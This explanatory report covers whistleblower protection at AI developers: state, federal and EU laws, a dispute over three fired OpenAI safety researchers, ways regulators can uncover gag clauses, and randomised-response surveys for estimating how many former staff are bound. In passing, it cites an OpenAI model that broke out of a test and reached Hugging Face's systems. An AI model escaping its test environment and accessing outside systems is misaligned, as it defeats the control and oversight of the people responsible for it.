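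The SEC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI. It usually won't confirm or deny an investigation, and its spokesman declined to do either when reporters asked about KBR, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint, never pursued it or is still working on it. KBR settled less than 14 months after the complaint against it. More than two years have passed since the OpenAI complaint, and the SEC has brought few such cases in that time, so a penalty looks unlikely.

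### What AI whistleblower laws protect

The SEC can do little for someone whose warning has nothing to do with investors. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI developers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

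Lawmakers have since tried to fill this gap in different ways.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Effect on a contract that forbids the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company | The developer may not make or enforce it |
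| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | No clear rule |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer or federal authorities | Workers could not sign their rights away |
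| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Workers cannot sign their rights away |

The table lists New York under its general law because whistleblowers there depend on that older statute. The RAISE Act, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

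California's SB 53 has the highest threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose an engineer believes that a model could help a criminal shut down one hospital's equipment and kill a dozen patients. SB 53 would not protect her warning unless the company had broken the Act's rules. The federal bill probably would protect it, because a dozen deaths are a substantial danger and she can describe exactly how they would happen.

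Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer the federal wording for this reason. They point out that federal employees have had the same standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up. One of their examples is an OpenAI model that broke out of a test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The example fits because she could have described the danger in detail without being able to name a law that anyone had broken.

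Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. Grassley's bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration, so a researcher fired for giving a warning could bring her case in open court.

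Except for the European directive, these laws protect reports to an employer or the authorities, but not to the public. Suppose a safety researcher in California has promised never to criticise her employer or reveal that promise. SB 53 would let her tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but not tell a journalist about it or explain to the journalist why she cannot comment.

The European directive allows more. A worker may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, so an engineer at Google's Paris office can rely on it, while her colleague in London needs section 43J. But like section 43J, the directive probably wouldn't let the Paris engineer reveal a lawful secret agreement.

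### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much it matters who receives information. The company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information involved.

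ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also feared that the way the company had communicated about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. *Fired OpenAI employees question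 the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) also reports that the two sides dispute the reason for the dismissals.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a real rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge between them, an outsider would need the policy, the messages, and some idea of how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes.

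The whistleblower laws would probably not have protected the messages. METR is a private non-profit and Balesni's contacts were at other companies, and neither is an authority listed in SB 53. A developer can therefore invite an independent evaluator and still discipline its own staff over what they tell it. Giving approved evaluators the same status as a government agency would close this gap. The researchers would have a better claim if they had first warned their managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that OpenAI dismissed them for doing so.

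*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August, although it could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI could decline this request, just as KBR could decline the one in the letter it received in 2014.

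### How to find a clause that nobody may mention

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify, and a company cannot refuse one merely because it promised someone secrecy. Even a mutual agreement like Neel Nanda's would not have allowed Anthropic to withhold the contract.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, already uses this power against AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported subjects do not include staff contracts, but the FTC could have reason to ask for them if, for example, a company advertised that its researchers were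 free to criticise its products while secretly paying them not to.

The wording of the demand matters. OpenAI put the threat to vested equity in the company agreement of a holding company and the promise of silence in a general release. A lawyer who asked only for "non-disclosure agreements" might have received neither. It would be safer to ask for every contract, policy, form, email or equity document that limits what a current or former worker may say, whatever its title.

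A regulator also needs to read every version of a contract. Foot Locker used several templates, depending on how an employee left. It began removing the waiver in March 2024 but missed some templates until June, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) explains. Someone who had read only an updated template in April would have concluded that the waiver was gone.

A regulator who reads a random sample of signed contracts can easily miss a version that few people signed. Suppose 500 people have signed contracts, and five senior people among them have a stricter version that forbids them from disclosing its existence. A regulator who reads 50 contracts chosen at random has about a 59% chance of missing all five. If the company instead has to produce one copy of each version and state how many people signed it, the regulator will find the stricter version by reading a handful of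 documents.

That works only if the company's list is complete, so the regulator should also require an executive to answer questions under oath. Three would cover most of the tricks in the earlier cases:

1. Has the company ever asked anyone to keep secret that an agreement exists, or that a particular promise in it exists?
2. For each version, when did the company use it, and how many people signed?
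3. Whom has the company released, and which duties still bind them?

The words "a particular promise" are there because OpenAI's exit agreement required people to keep its terms secret but did not clearly forbid them from disclosing that it existed. The last question would have revealed OpenAI's partial releases. Anthropic could avoid giving Oliver Habryka a plain answer on a web forum, but an executive who lies under oath risks prosecution. Heinrich's testimony revealed KBR's form even though he was defending the company.

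Tips still help a regulator decide where to look. A signer can send a photograph of one page, and the regulator can then demand the rest without revealing that anyone has complained. It should ask several companies for the same documents at about the same time, because if only one small employer receives a demand, its managers might suspect the last person who left. For the same reason, the regulator should not demand a list of employees who have spoken to the authorities.

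After a regulator finds a clause, it still has to tell the people who signed it. KBR's settlement is the best model, because it required the company to send each person the order and prove that it had tried to reach them. The Foot Locker order contains no such requirement, so some of the 148 signers may still believe they have given up their awards. An AI developer's former staff would also need to be told that they may tell anyone they signed the agreement, which KBR's employees were not told.

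## Surveys that let bound people answer without admitting anything

Researchers can't subpoena contracts, so they have to ask the people who signed them. If the survey asks directly, "Have you signed an agreement whose existence you must hide?", a bound person can say yes and break the agreement, say no and lie, or refuse to answer and look as if she has something to hide. Since the 1960s, statisticians have developed surveys that estimate how many people would truthfully say yes without identifying them.

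### Spinners and coins

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, argued that people would have less reason to evade a sensitive question if chance kept their answers private. Rao (2017), in *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique*, revisits his procedure, which used a spinner. Applied to existence gags, it would work like this:

1. Three-quarters of the dial reads "I am under an existence gag" and the rest reads "I am not".
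2. The respondent spins the pointer where the interviewer cannot see it.
3. She says only whether the statement it lands on is true of her.

The interviewer hears "yes" but does not know which statement it refers to. If p is the share of people who are bound, the share who say yes is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p). The interviewer knows how the dial is divided, so she can calculate p from the share who say yes.

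In a later version, chance forces some people to say yes. Take an invented example in which 200 former employees of an AI developer each flip two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads, a chance of one in four, says yes whatever the truth. Everyone else answers truthfully. If 110 people, or 55%, say yes, then

p = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%

About 50 people had to say yes because of their coin flips, which leaves 60 yeses among 150 truthful answers. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would typically miss by chance, is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200) / 0.75, or about 4.7 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 31% and 49%. Warner's spinner would give a standard error of about 7 points with the same 200 people.

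A single yes reveals much less than it would in an ordinary survey. About 80 of the 200 people are bound, and all of them say yes. About 30 of the 120 free people also say yes because of how their coins landed. Someone who says yes therefore has about a 73% chance (80/110) of being bound, up from 40% before she answered. If everyone follows the rules, someone who says no must be free.

The surveyor can protect people more by forcing more of them to say yes, but the estimate then becomes less precise:

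| Share forced to say yes | Chance that a person who says yes is bound | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.5 points |
| One in four | 73% | 4.7 points |
| One in two | 57% | 6.5 points |
| Three in four | 47% | 10.1 points |

The protection also weakens if the surveyor repeats the question. A bound person says yes every time, while a free person who flips new coins for each survey will rarely say yes three times in a row. Someone who gives three yeses has about a 98% chance of being bound. A surveyor who asks every year would have to tell people to reuse their first coin result.

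With an estimate of p, outsiders can calculate how likely a silent person is to be bound. Suppose 12 of the 200 have publicly said they are free, as in the roll call of former OpenAI staff. That is a tenth of the 120 free people, so s is 0.1, and a silent person has about a 43% chance of being bound. The survey measures what people believe about their contracts, which is the right input for the formula.

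### When people ignore the coins

A free person who gets two heads has to give a false answer that makes her look bound, and she may refuse. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) cites this reluctance as the reason Warner's design and many of its variants do not completely eliminate evasive answers. In the invented example, suppose one in five bound people says no, and so does one in five free people with two heads. Only 44% would then say yes, and the estimate would fall from 40% to about 25%.

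Refusals also weaken everyone else's protection. If no free person ever says yes, a yes can come only from someone who is bound, so bound people stop saying it too. Economic theory therefore predicts that randomised response will work no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) tested this in the laboratory in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*. They found that randomised response worked better than predicted, although behaviour moved towards the prediction when participants could learn from other people's experience. Former employees who are surveyed only once have little chance to learn this way, so the theory is a stronger objection to a yearly survey than to a one-off.

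In the crosswise model, the respondent reads two statements, such as "I am under an existence gag" and "My mother was born between January and March", and reports only whether their answers to the two are the same or different, so neither reply sounds like an admission. But the method is considered more prone to random answering, which would make a rare gag look more common than it is. If 5% of people were bound and a fifth of respondents picked a reply at random, the survey estimate would be about 14%.

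List experiments hide each person's answer in a total. The surveyor randomly splits people into two groups and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other group gets the same four plus "I am under an existence gag". Everyone reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people are bound. This method needs a much larger sample because half the respondents never see the sensitive statement, and because the number of harmless statements that are true varies from person to person. If each harmless statement is true of half the people, 200 respondents give a standard error of about 15 points. Matching the coin survey's 4.7 points would take about 2,000 respondents, roughly four times the number of former OpenAI staff who may have signed.

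### The experiment in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling, a method that does not rely on respondents to follow the coins. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, asking whether their supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly chose which workers to ask directly and which to ask using hard garbling. Under hard garbling, the survey system recorded every yes as a yes, but also recorded two answers in every ten as yes whatever the worker said. The interviewers explained this to workers in advance. A worker whose record leaked could blame the system for the yes.

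The researchers knew how many answers the system had set to yes, so they could correct the totals. They dropped 101 interviews because one interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers, and one more because the worker was under 18.

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it under hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
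| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The paper's headline figures are larger, with increases of 290% for physical harassment, 271% for sexual harassment and 45% for threats. They compare hard garbling with the most basic version of the direct survey, in which only about six workers reported physical harassment and seven reported sexual harassment, so one or two more reports would have changed those percentages a lot. The table includes everyone the interviewers asked directly, so the tripling it shows in reports of physical harassment is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

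The researchers had no independent record of who had suffered harassment, so they could not check whether the extra reports were true. Some workers might have used the method to accuse an innocent supervisor. Boudreau and colleagues think this unlikely because of the stigma attached to victims. They also found no consistent sign that the extra reports came from workers with enough schooling to compete for a supervisor's job.

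Workers may have responded to the script, which told them it was safe to report, rather than to the switching itself. The interviewers also asked everyone directly about another sensitive subject, whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave, and workers who had heard the script were no more likely to say yes. This suggests that they understood which questions the method protected. The researchers still consider the matter open and propose a trial that keeps the script but switches only one answer in 100.

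### Surveying an AI developer's former staff

Someone running such a survey at an AI developer would have far fewer people to ask. This would matter less if the 200 people in the invented example were everyone who had left the company, because the only uncertainty would then come from the coins, and the standard error would fall from 4.7 points to about 3.2. But if only 5% of a sample of 200 were bound, the standard error would be about 4.3 points, so the surveyor could barely distinguish that share from zero. The method could have detected a standard exit agreement like OpenAI's, but it would miss a special agreement that only five senior people had signed.

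People missing from the survey would probably cause larger errors than the coin flips. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had to rely on an incomplete list of former staff, and many people on any such list will ignore a survey. Suppose that 200 of 500 former employees reply and the estimate is 40%. If none of the other 300 are bound, the true share is 16%, and if all of them are, it is 76%. Bound people have more reason to ignore the survey, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

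In Bangladesh, the manufacturer's personnel department supplied the phone numbers, and the researchers surveyed 63% of the workers they tried to recruit. An AI developer could also supply a complete list, but a company willing to do that could publish how many people had signed. The company's involvement might also discourage people from answering. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* reports, based on interviews with current and former staff, that many do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system.

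No published survey of AI developers' staff appears to have used randomised answers, list experiments or hard garbling. These methods are uncommon in other fields too. In *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found surprisingly few applications of randomised response half a century after it was introduced. So there is no reliable estimate of how many people at AI developers are under an existence gag, only the roll call's rough figure for OpenAI.

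The closest existing project is an anonymous survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit. It asks employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. To protect respondents, AIWI makes every question optional and does not record IP addresses. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee cannot easily tell whether they do.

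Coin flips would reduce this problem. A leaked yes would prove little, so the surveyor could send each former employee a personal link, which would prevent impostors and repeat answers. Respondents would not have to trust the surveyor with the truth, because the surveyor would never learn how their coins fell. The company might still find out that they had taken part, and at least one AI company has reacted badly to outside scrutiny. The Information reports that that company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

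### Does a randomised yes break the contract?

Courts do not appear to have decided whether a bound person who says yes in such a survey has disclosed her agreement. She could argue that she revealed nothing, because some free people also said yes and nobody can tell her answer from theirs. The company could reply that her yes raised the chance that she is bound from 40% to 73%, and that she would have said yes however her coins fell. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade people to disclose its terms "directly or indirectly". That wording would help the company, because a hint is a natural example of indirect disclosure.

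A bound respondent can argue more strongly that her answer disclosed nothing if the surveyor forces more people to say yes. If three in four are forced, her yes raises the probability that she is bound only from 40% to 47%, and a court would have trouble calling that a disclosure. Hard garbling, as used in Bangladesh, is the riskiest method for her because the interviewer hears her real answer. An online form could avoid this by switching answers on her own device before sending them, if she trusted the software.

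A government agency could run the survey instead. OpenAI's exit agreement let signers give information to agencies, so they could probably have answered even a direct question. An agency that can demand the contracts would learn more by reading them, but many agencies that study AI cannot demand them.

Before the survey, an independent surveyor could also ask each company to confirm in writing that taking part would not breach any agreement with the company. A company that has never used an existence gag loses nothing by confirming this, so a refusal would be some evidence that it has used one. The evidence would be weak if the company's lawyers refuse every such request, and stronger if its competitors had already agreed.
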